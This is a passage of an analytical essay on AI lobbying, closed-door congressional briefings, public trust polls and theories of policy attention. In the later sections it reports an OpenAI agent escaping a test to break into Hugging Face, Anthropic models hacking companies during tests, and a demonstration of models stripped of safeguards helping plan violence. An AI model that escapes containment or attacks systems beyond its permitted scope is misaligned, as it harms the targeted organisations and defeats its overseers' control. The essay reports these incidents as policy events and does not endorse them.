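More than 3,500 of the federal lobbyists registered in 2025, or 26%, lobbied on AI, according to a Public Citizen count reported by Sludge (2026). That number had risen by nearly 170% in three years, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. Much of the growth followed ChatGPT's release. The number of clients lobbying on AI tripled in 2023, according to an OpenSecrets analysis cited by Truthout.

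A lobbyist who mentioned AI in a single disclosure counts as much in these totals as one who worked on nothing else. Software and services companies employed 30% of the AI lobbyists, and the rest worked for clients in fields such as health care, finance and defence. A hospital group's lobbyist may know a lot about diagnostic software and nothing about frontier models.

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. These figures don't seem to come from the same series, because a 36% rise to $53 million implies about $39 million in early 2025, which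 is more than the record reported for the end of that year. They therefore don't show that spending jumped by $16 million in one quarter.

The frontier developers spend much less than that on their own lobbying. OpenAI spent nearly $3 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone, again more than OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The subjects Anthropic lobbied on included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. The disclosures list subjects and amounts, but not what the lobbyists told the people they lobbied.

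Developers also lobby against each other. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill that would protect frontier developers from liability for certain disasters, including those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. Anthropic was backing a rival bill that would make developers publish information about public safety and child protection. A legislator could ask each company what was wrong with the other's bill and learn more than either would volunteer. This works only where the companies disagree. If a rule would burden both, such as a licensing requirement for every frontier model, she would need to ask someone else.

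The Camp experiments tested only whether a lobbyist's information made legislators publicly support something, so they are weak evidence that all this lobbying achieves little. AI companies often want to stop or amend a bill, which can require only one sympathetic committee chair and not show up in a list of cosponsors. The experiments also left out hired lobbyists who work for many clients.

### The closed-door briefings of 2026

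The classified briefings that OpenAI and Anthropic gave to House Homeland Security Committee staff in April 2026 were part of a larger effort. Axios reports that OpenAI also briefed the White House and several House and Senate committees that week. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, was also holding private roundtables with AI executives. ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March, according to Andrea.

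Holding some of these meetings in private makes sense because a public explanation of how a model finds security flaws could help attackers. But rival companies and independent researchers can't correct claims made in meetings they don't attend. The committee could reduce this problem by inviting its own specialists with security clearance to question the companies.

Garbarino said such meetings help Congress to ask "the right questions". But members seem to have been most affected by the separate demonstration in which they saw models without safeguards help to plan violence. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and said afterwards that AI needed guardrails. Members said the demonstration had made regulation feel more urgent.

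Members learned from the demonstration that people can disable a model's safeguards, which is undisputed and relevant to any bill on the subject. To judge how much danger this adds, they would also need to know what someone could have found with a search engine instead, and how often the model's advice would have worked. A frightening example can draw legislators' attention to AI risk in an hour without giving them that information.

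### Do briefings inform or persuade?

A briefing informs legislative staff if it helps them judge a proposal more accurately, whatever they decide, and persuades them if it moves them towards the speaker's position. A good briefing can do both, so a rise in support does not show whether it informed them, persuaded them or both.

Zelizer's briefing on one bill is a rare example of information reducing support. The briefing described a serious drafting error in the bill. Legislators who heard about the error were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill than the others, even though the sponsor had since fixed it. Only about a quarter of the 76 legislators received this briefing, and Zelizer singled out the bill after the fact, so the estimate is shaky. Still, it suggests that legislators were listening to what he told them and not just doing the caucus a favour.

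ControlAI's briefings aim to increase both legislators' attention to AI risk and their understanding of it. García Martínez tells advocates never to lie, to say how certain they are and to admit when a subject is outside their expertise. She also writes that "lessons from sales often apply to advocacy". She starts by showing members the 2023 statement and its famous signatories, rather than by arguing that AI could cause extinction. She brings polls and newspaper articles to show that voters care, and uses lines that members can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built".

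A briefing can be accurate and still leave out what a legislator needs. The list of signatories is an elite cue that shows some leading scientists and executives take the risk of extinction seriously, but not how many equally qualified people disagree. Similarly, a company can truthfully say that a bill would raise its costs without mentioning how much an accident would harm everyone else.

Legislative staff can test a speaker by asking for the best argument against their proposal and what evidence would make them drop it. A speaker who can't answer either question is probably there only to persuade. Staff can then put the same claims to someone with the opposite interest. If both sides agree on a fact, such as whether current law protects whistleblowers at AI companies, staff can probably rely on it. If they disagree, staff need to find out whether the dispute is about a fact that a permanent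 expert body could check or a forecast that nobody can check.

It also helps to measure learning separately from agreement. Before a meeting, a staffer could write down her position on a bill and answer a few factual questions about it, then do the same a week after the meeting. If her position has changed but her answers are no better, she has probably responded to the speaker's reputation, charm or sense of urgency.

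Researchers could do this on a larger scale by having company lobbyists, safety campaigners and nonpartisan staffers give the same facts to randomly chosen offices. If the three groups of offices learned equally well but their positions moved in different directions, the messengers would be influencing them beyond the facts themselves. Each role would need several people, so that one person's likeability could not decide the result.

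## Whom the public trusts about AI

Voters don't get briefings on AI bills, so many will judge a bill by who supports it and who would enforce it. Polls often combine four questions about trust in AI: whom people trust to build it, to use it, to regulate it and to tell the truth about it. One person can answer each differently. A nurse might trust a university to build software that reads scans and her hospital to use it, but want someone else to write the safety rules. She might also think an AI company's engineers are brilliant but doubt its chief executive's honesty.

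### Trust to build AI

In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked about building AI and regulating it separately. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the study in June 2018. Respondents rated their confidence in various organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public" and, in a separate question, to "manage the development and use of AI" in the public's best interests. Each person rated five of 15 organisations on each question, so only about 670 people rated any one of them.

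| Organisation | Confident it would develop AI in the public interest | Confident it would manage AI in the public interest |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | Not asked |
| US military | 49% | Not asked |
| Technology companies | 44% | 41% |
| US federal government | Not asked under this name | 26% |

"Confident" means a great deal or a fair amount of confidence. The figures for the military and the federal government come from different questions, so they don't show that Americans would rather have the military than the federal government regulate AI. Technology companies scored about the same on both questions, which suggests that the wording explains little of the gap between the military and the government, but that is only one comparison.

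People had less confidence in each individual company they were asked about than in "tech companies" as a group. More than four in ten had no confidence in Facebook, which had recently been through a scandal over its users' data. A poll about "AI companies" may therefore overstate how much people trust the ones they have heard of.

Those answers are more than eight years old. In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". The share was the same in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Because the question combines developing and using AI, respondents could not indicate that they trusted a company like OpenAI to develop it but did not trust their own bank to use it.

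Polls that campaigners pay for tend to produce starker results. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* describes a survey of 2,257 likely voters published in December 2025 by Demand Progress, which opposes blocking state AI laws. Only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". This is a higher bar than Pew's, because a person can expect a company to behave fairly responsibly and still think it should give safety a higher priority. At least 74% of each group also agreed that large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, but respondents were accepting or rejecting a statement, a format that inflates agreement.

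The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence was also conducted for a campaign, by the firm behind Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Such polls can be accurate, but they are weaker evidence than polls by organisations that aren't trying to pass or defeat a bill, because the sponsor chooses the questions and decides which answers to publicise.

### Trust to use AI

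Americans have become somewhat more willing to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 31% trusted them some or a lot to do so, up from 21% in 2023. Most people still don't have much trust, and "businesses" is a broad category that includes both florists and insurers that use AI to reject claims.

Public support for using AI in decisions varies with the task. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 34% would let AI help with hiring without making the final decision, and 26% would let it help with parole decisions.

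The best British evidence covers eight uses of AI. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, analysed a survey that the research organisation NatCen carried out with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which study AI's effects on society. Respondents rated how beneficial each use was and how much it concerned them. The researchers subtracted concern from benefit to get a score between −3 and +3.

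AI that detects cancer in scans scored well with everyone. Facial recognition by the police averaged 1.5 among the most right-wing third of respondents and 0.8 among the most left-wing third. The gap was wider for AI that decides who can claim welfare, which scored 0.2 on the right and −0.6 on the left. Driverless cars scored −0.7 with both groups. Personal exposure also mattered. Police facial recognition concerned 57% of Black respondents, compared with 39% of the public.

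These scores don't distinguish trust in the organization using the AI from approval of the task. A left-wing respondent may distrust the police, or may object to anyone scanning faces in the street. Researchers could separate the two by asking about the same software used by the police, a supermarket and a hospital.

### Trust to regulate AI

The results of American polls on who should regulate AI depend on how many answers people may give and which ones are on the list. One Fox News poll made voters choose a single overseer. A later one, reported in Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), asked about each body separately. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a question on whether the federal government or state governments "should take the lead".

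| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | Industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Balara | 1,002 registered voters, May 2026 | How much responsibility each should have | "A great deal": industry 54%, federal government 51%, states 39% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adults, February–March 2026 | Federal or state lead | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |

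In December the industry was the most common choice, but only because the poll listed the states, Congress and the president separately. Together those three received 61%. About one voter in ten wanted no regulation.

The industry also narrowly came first in May, but "responsibility" is ambiguous. People can hold an oil company responsible for cleaning up its spills without trusting it to write the rules on drilling. Some of the 54% may have meant that AI companies should police themselves, and others that the companies should pay for the damage they cause.

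People who prefer to let the AI industry monitor itself don't necessarily want light rules. In the December poll, women and voters under 30 were the groups that preferred self-monitoring, and they were also more likely than men and older voters to want AI developed cautiously. They may have had less faith in Congress.

### Wanting rules from a government people doubt

Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI but doubt that it can do so well. In the February survey, 67% told Pew they had little or no confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively". In a January poll of 1,005 registered voters, Fox News (2026) found that 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has changed little since 2023. Yet in Annenberg's spring survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8%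 said too much.

Many of these must be the same people. If both surveys represent American adults, the overlap is at least

67% + 65% − 100% = 32%

so about a third of the country, at a minimum, wants more regulation from a government it doesn't expect to regulate well. By the same sum, the overlap is at least 51% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans. Sampling error could move these figures by several points.

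People can consistently believe that the government should act on AI and doubt that it will manage to. Their doubts can also concern its willingness more than its skill, since most voters told Reuters/Ipsos that neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking AI risks seriously enough. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports similar doubts about government policy. Low confidence is also unsurprising among people who say the government has done too little, because they are already criticising it.

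Pew's 2026 figures don't fit another possible explanation, that people distrust the government but distrust companies more. Slightly more people lacked confidence in the government (67%) than in companies (59%), and the same was true within each party. The two figures are only loosely comparable, though, because Pew asked about the government's effectiveness and the companies' responsibility. Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2015 study by Pitlik and Kouba, which suggests that people prefer government regulation when they trust the government more than major companies. Pew's figures fit better with an older study by Aghion and colleagues, which found that people who distrust others in general want more regulation, even where they think their government is corrupt.

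Small changes in question wording also make the government look more or less trusted. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that in March 2025, 47% of people had little or no trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively. When Pew asked about confidence in "the U.S. government", 62% had little or none the year before and 67% the year after. It is more likely that some people trust their country but not its government than that opinion swung by 15 points and back.

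### When the presidency changes hands

Trust in the government to regulate AI depends partly on which party is in charge. Pew asked the same question in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and in 2026 under Donald Trump. The table shows the share of each party's supporters who had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

| | Own party's president in office | Other party's president in office |
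|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 54% (2024) | 74% (2026) |
| Republicans | 61% (2026) | 70% (2024) |

Confidence fell by 20 points among Democrats when they lost the presidency and rose by nine points among Republicans when they won it. But most people in both parties lacked confidence even when their own party was in power, so electing a different president would probably not fix this lack of confidence.

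The change may reflect policy as well as party loyalty, because Trump favours fast AI development and opposes most new rules. The timing suggests that loyalty matters. By late March 2025, about ten weeks into Trump's term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI (The Next Web, 2026). Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but few voters can have followed that closely.

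Opinions of companies have also split by party. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly rose from 59% to 65%, while the share of Republicans fell from 60% to 53%. Companies don't belong to a party, so the split may mean that voters increasingly see AI firms as allies of the administration. If that continues, a bill to restrain those firms could come to look like a Democratic cause.

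For now, AI is not one party's issue. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". Roughly eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That question came closer to loss of control than any other in these polls, but it did not cover whom people trusted to prevent it.

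In the same poll, 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, so at most a third approved. This may reflect his general unpopularity more than his AI policy, since his ratings on other issues were also low. Financial Express' *Trump approval hits new low at 26%* reports that only 26% approved of his handling of the economy and 28% of his handling of Iran.

Democrats gained little from this. Daily Sabah reports that about four in ten people trusted neither party on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle AI better. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher from Utah, was frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation but doubted that Democrats would do more. "You're all just sitting there," she said of politicians in Washington.

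An April poll seems to show something different. In Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 51% of voters said Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. These figures leave 3% for all other answers, so voters who trusted neither party apparently had to pick one.

### Trust in other countries

Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37% the United States and 27% China. People in most of these countries have probably never read an AI law, so their answers may mostly reflect what they think of those governments in general.

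The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and 43% thought existing laws were adequate. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. These last figures measure trust in the systems rather than in the organisations behind them, and someone can rely on a translation app every day without trusting its maker to obey the law.

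In Britain, demand for AI laws has grown and differs little between left and right. Sippy and colleagues report that 72% of people said they would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations banned some uses and guided the rest, up from 62% in 2023. The figure was 76% on the left and 70% on the right. Fewer people, 58% on the left and 55% on the right, said a government regulator's approval of an AI system would reassure them, though respondents could choose both answers.

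However, the question doesn't measure confidence in the British government. A person could find the idea of a good law comforting and still expect ministers to write a bad one. The answers therefore can't show whether the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024 had the kind of effect that Trump's return had in the United States.

### Trust to tell the truth

There is much less evidence about whom people believe about whether AI is dangerous. Zhang and Dafoe measured whether people expected organisations to act in the public interest, and suggested that later surveys should also cover honesty, competence and transparency. A source can have one of these qualities and lack another. For example, a company's safety researcher may know exactly how a model behaves but have a reason to keep quiet, and an honest professor may never have had access to the model.

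In the Rutgers survey, 76% of Americans wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed. This is indirect evidence that many people may not trust employers to disclose it voluntarily, though people who do trust them might still want a rule just in case.

It is harder to tell whether the public trusts warnings from AI companies. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026, in which 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. Of all respondents, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. The poll can't show whether the companies' calls persuaded anyone. A company's warning about its own product should be more believable than its praise, because the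 warning could cost it money, but listeners who suspect the company of trying to hold back its rivals have reason to discount the warning.

Researchers could measure credibility by randomly attributing one factual claim about AI to a company head, a professor, a general or a senator, then asking people whether they believe it.

### What trust allows legislators to do

Judging by the 2018 figures, a bill's sponsors would reassure the most people by citing university researchers, and state legislators from both parties also rank academics highly as advisers. Military officers might help with voters who distrust universities. A company's endorsement suggests that the bill is workable, but also that the industry may have written it. Citing an expert is less decisive when opponents can cite one too, as they usually can on catastrophic risk.

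Trust also affects which body a law can put in charge of AI. If Congress gives the job to a department that answers to the president, many voters' confidence in the regulator may rise or fall with each change of president, whatever the regulator does. Confidence in a bipartisan commission whose members serve fixed terms might be steadier, but these polls didn't test that.

In Gallup's spring 2025 survey on AI, about seven in ten Americans wanted independent experts to run safety tests. The FRONTIER Act's outside assessors are close to what they wanted, but people who distrust the Commerce Department may also distrust the assessors it licenses.

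Many voters have no firm view on whether Washington or the states should lead on regulating AI, which gives legislators considerable freedom. A third of Annenberg's respondents weren't sure, including 28% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. People who are unsure are the most likely to take cues from political elites, so party leaders may shape opinion on this question more than it constrains them. Voters can also prefer that Washington lead without wanting to stop the states from acting. In the Demand Progress poll, 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to fight Republican attempts to block state AI laws.

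Self-regulation without outside oversight has little public support. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, many doubted that the companies could regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting safety standards. But Culpepper's account of quiet politics implies that an unpopular arrangement can last for years if few voters follow the issue.

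### Demand for law or resignation

Distrust of companies could lead people to demand laws, or to conclude that nobody can control AI and stop asking. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* argues for the first outcome, citing tighter rules for banks after the 2008 financial crisis and Germany's closure of its nuclear power plants after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Both cases involved a disaster as well as distrust, so they can't show what distrust does alone. Few companies have been less trusted than Facebook was in 2018, yet Congress passed no general privacy law in the next five years.

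The AI polls suggest that distrust leads people to demand regulation more than it makes them give up on it. In Pew's 2026 survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in both companies and the government. In Annenberg's summer survey of 1,320 adults, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But Democrats tend to favour regulating business anyway, so distrust may not be the reason for the difference.

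Zhang and Dafoe found that individuals' trust in companies, governments and international bodies did not predict whether they supported developing AI. With genetically modified food, by contrast, people who distrusted the industry and its regulators tended to oppose the technology. The analysis was exploratory. It also measured support for AI, not for laws about it, and someone who supports AI may still distrust the companies and want strict rules.

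Resignation may affect what people do about AI more than what they tell pollsters. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Zhang and Dafoe also cite a British survey in which a large majority felt unable to influence how AI develops. People who feel this way can still tell a pollster that they want a law, since that takes little effort, but they may be less likely to write to a representative or change their vote. Legislators who don't hear from constituents have little reason to act.

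Annenberg's surveys could help settle the question, because 1,241 people answered both the spring and summer waves. Between those waves, the share who thought the government had done too little rose by about three points, which could be chance. Annenberg did not ask about trust in companies. If it did so in later waves, and also asked whether people had contacted a politician about AI, researchers could see whether those who lost trust became more or less active.

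## What makes attention to AI risk rise and fall

Attention to AI in Washington changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026. Distrust of AI companies was equally common in both years, so it doesn't explain when politicians take an interest in AI. Political scientists have three well-known explanations of why attention to a problem rises and falls, and each implies something different about AI.

### Three theories of attention

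In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs argued that most national "crises" reflect a cycle of rising interest and then boredom, rather than changes in real conditions. At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then something alarms the public, and people are eager to solve it quickly. Their interest declines when they realise what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Eventually their attention moves to another issue, but the agencies and programmes that governments set up in the meantime usually survive.

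For AI, Downs's theory predicts alarm after ChatGPT, then talk of what regulation would cost, then falling attention. Gupta (2015) points out that the five stages are only the best known of Downs's three sets of propositions. Downs also thought the cycle was most likely when a problem hurts a minority and its causes benefit many other people. AI partly fits, since far more people use chatbots than have suffered serious harm from them. But AI models keep becoming more capable, so new reasons for alarm may arise before people get bored.

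Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed the theory of punctuated equilibrium in 1993. They observed that a legislature can consider only a few subjects at a time and leaves the rest to small groups of officials and specialists. These groups keep control as long as everyone else regards their subject as technical, so policy hardly changes for years. Then someone redefines the subject, for example by presenting chatbots as a danger to children instead of a software product, and other committees, courts or states take it up. The theory predicts that AI policy will hardly change for a long time, then change suddenly and settle into a new arrangement rather than return to the old one.

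Thomas Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents as "focusing events". He defines these as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Most of the events he studied changed which issues dominated their field, and interest groups often tried to spread or contain the issue afterwards. If he is right, attention to AI should rise more after accidents than after product launches or open letters.

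The theories can be combined, because an accident can start Downs's cycle or end a small group's control of policy on a subject. They disagree most about what happens without a new accident. Downs expects attention to fade, while Baumgartner and Jones expect a jump in attention to leave lasting changes in who makes policy.

### What the counts measure

Most of the available series come from two reports by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The federal bill counts come from Hatz and colleagues, and the state bill counts from IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). A dash means there is no comparable figure.

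| What was counted | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
| AI bills proposed in Congress | 88 | 181 | – | – |
| State AI laws passed | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| State AI bills aimed at the private sector | – | 86 | – | 589 |
| Federal AI regulations | – | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| Mentions of AI in 75 countries' legislatures | – | 1,557 | 1,889 | – |

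Stanford HAI counts witnesses rather than hearings, so its figure would rise if committees invited more people to each hearing. It counts a state law only if the final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so a budget that used the phrase once would count but a law that referred only to "automated decisions" would not. The National Conference of State Legislatures' figures for private-sector bills leave out bills about states' own use of AI.

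Combining different organisations' counts can create false trends. For 2023, Hatz and colleagues report that states introduced 191 AI bills and enacted 14, but Stanford HAI counts 49 laws. For 2025, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports more than 1,000 bills and roughly 100 laws, while Stanford HAI counts 150 laws. Comparing the 14 laws with the 150 would suggest more than tenfold growth, but Stanford HAI's own count only tripled.

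None of these counts measures concern about catastrophe. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa draw on a University of Florida project that sorted the 2025 state bills by subject. The largest group, 20% of the bills, dealt with how state agencies buy and use AI. Consumer protection had 113 bills, and transparency and labels had 91. The other two subjects in the top five were child safety and biometrics, including deepfakes. Together, the five accounted for more than half of the bills.

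A rising number of AI bills shows that legislators are busy with AI, but not that they are afraid of it, since some bills promote it. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 technology bills that members of Congress introduced that month. Judging by the short descriptions, about five dealt with dangerous abilities or security failures in frontier models. Another would help farmers get access to AI, and one would have the Department of Labor "promote the necessity" of AI to protect apprentices' jobs.

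Nobody seems to have published a count of news stories that uses the same outlets and search terms from 2022 to late 2026, but several studies cited in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* found a sharp increase in AI news. That paper distinguishes the intensity of coverage from its resonance (how relevant the public finds the issue). More coverage doesn't necessarily mean more alarm. A review of 30 studies, described in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, found that coverage had grown strongly but was largely positive and focused on the economy.

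The yearly figures also stop before the most dramatic events. The only number for 2026 is a partial one from IAPP, which reports estimates of at least 240 new state bills by 1 February. Evidence for the rest of the year has to come from the order of events.

### ChatGPT and the extinction statement

The biggest jump in the table followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Congress heard from five witnesses on AI in 2017 and 18 in 2022, an average increase of about 29% a year. In 2023 the number rose sevenfold. Baumgartner and Jones describe sudden changes like this, although they developed their theory mainly to explain policy, and Congress passed no general AI law that year. A full test of their theory would also need decades of data to show whether very small and very large changes are both more common than a bell curve implies.

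Birkland's theory explains the rise in attention in 2023 less well. ChatGPT's release was sudden and widely known, but it was a product launch with no obvious victims. ChatGPT seems to have drawn attention because anyone could try it. A senator who had ignored years of reports on AI could ask it to write a speech and see the result in seconds.

News coverage also focused more on danger after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to find words associated with particular situations, such as warnings or being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related situation rose from 37.7% before the release to 44.8% afterwards, and warnings became up to three times as common. The method is imprecise. For example, it can count the word "safe" as a sign of risk, so a company's claim that its chatbot is safe might add to the total.

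Attention was already high and rising when the statement on extinction risk signed by AI company heads came out on 30 May 2023, so the statement could not have started the rise. The Senate Judiciary Committee had begun a series of hearings on AI two weeks earlier. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), published on 17 May, reported that most Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. The statement may have made it more respectable for politicians to discuss extinction, but yearly totals can't separate its effect from ChatGPT's.

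### The turn towards competitiveness

In 2025 Congress still paid attention to AI, but the subject changed. It heard 102 witnesses that year, 22% fewer than in 2023 but more than five times as many as in 2022. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety and replaced it with one that aimed to remove barriers to American leadership. According to Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025), committees held four AI hearings in one week of September. At one, three witnesses argued that Congress should override state AI rules to keep states from stifling innovation. The record of a hearing that month, *AI at a Crossroads* (House Judiciary Committee Democrats), includes the White House plan "Winning the Race".

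All of this counts as attention to AI, though much of it concerned the risk of overregulation. The count of federal regulations has the same problem, because it includes orders that cancel safety rules as well as orders that create them. The count hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but the 2025 total includes Trump's order to remove barriers.

Downs's theory fits this period fairly well, because politicians had begun to talk about what regulation would cost. But the decline he predicted was small. State legislatures passed more AI laws in 2025 than in 2024, so some activity had moved from Washington to the states, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. The rise in state laws could also be a delayed effect of the alarm in 2023. Hogwood (1985) found that government organisational activity, such as setting up agencies, peaks at the same time as public concern or just after it.

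The new emphasis on competition came with a new president and a new Senate majority. Neither boredom nor an accident explains that, so a theory of attention has to be combined with an account of who won the election.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with hacking abilities, to selected customers. Members at that month's House roundtable were worried about the model, but it did not dominate the legislative agenda. *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the main technology subjects in Congress that month were data privacy and the renewal of a surveillance law.

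The executive branch showed more interest. In May the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command launched a joint task force, according to *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026). On 2 June Trump signed an order on frontier AI and national security, and the White House then negotiated voluntary standards with AI companies for their new models. The Commerce Department placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models for part of June.

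The release of Mythos does not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it had no visible victims and officials learned more about the danger in private briefings than the public did. Attention rose among a few people with access to the details, which resembles quiet politics more than public alarm. Although the government's response followed the release, Mythos may not have caused it, since the administration was already treating AI as a matter of national security.

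### How the Hugging Face attack reached Congress

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 comes much closer to Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, it harmed a company that many software developers rely on, and it suggested that a future escape could be worse. The last date below comes from LaCasse, and the others come from Lau and colleagues.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
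| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI said its agent was responsible, and Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing and incident reports |
| 23 July | House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 27 July | Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the attack |
| 28 July | More than 1,000 AI company employees said society might need the option to "buy time" |
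| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests |
| 31 July | Watchdog groups and experts asked Congress to investigate the attack |
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about a planned investigation |

For five days, Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI's agent was behind the attack. The public had heard about a hack but did not know that an AI system had escaped from a test. Anyone can see an oil spill or a burning factory, but people may learn that an AI agent caused an incident only if a developer admits it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, people might have taken the attack for ordinary cybercrime and demanded better passwords.

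The attack gave legislators a reason to introduce bills that others had mostly written already. The bills came too quickly for anyone to have designed them around it. The FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill both existed in draft before OpenAI's disclosure, and Reuters reports that Warner had already proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing. This fits Kingdon's streams, which Signé traces to a 1972 theory in which problems and solutions exist independently and combine unpredictably.

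Interest groups then drew different lessons from the attack. The watchdog groups wanted Congress to examine OpenAI's conduct. Nvidia and other companies launched an alliance to promote open AI tools, and pointed out that Hugging Face had contained the breach with a Chinese model that anyone can download. They treated the attack as a reason not to restrict open models. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes how policy entrepreneurs use stories to give such events meaning and win support for their policies. Birkland's theory predicts that groups will compete in this way, but it doesn't predict which will win.

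Attention had not faded by September, though the attack was no longer the only reason. Three senators were negotiating an AI safety bill, and people familiar with the talks said their main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. His resignation did no physical damage, but it gave journalists a personal story to tell. Nisbet (2006) lists journalists' need for a narrative, lobbying and competition from other issues among the drivers of media attention cycles. The senators might have paid less attention to Coxon if the attack had not happened first.

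The attack therefore only partly supports Birkland's theory. It brought AI security to the front of the agenda, but ChatGPT and Coxon's resignation each moved Congress without an accident. Safety campaigners may not need a disaster to get lawmakers' attention, and other incidents may not have the same effect as this one. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that the effects of focusing events vary by time and field. It is too early to test Downs's prediction that attention will decline, especially since he did not say how long each stage should last. Someone who already believed in his cycle would attribute any dip in attention in 2027 to boredom.

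### Why concern can stay level while salience rises

The public's belief that AI could endanger humanity has hardly changed since 2023, despite all of these events.

| Reuters/Ipsos poll | Who answered | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Adults | AI could threaten civilisation | 61% |
| August 2025 | Adults | AI could risk the future of mankind | 58% |
| October 2026 | Registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% |

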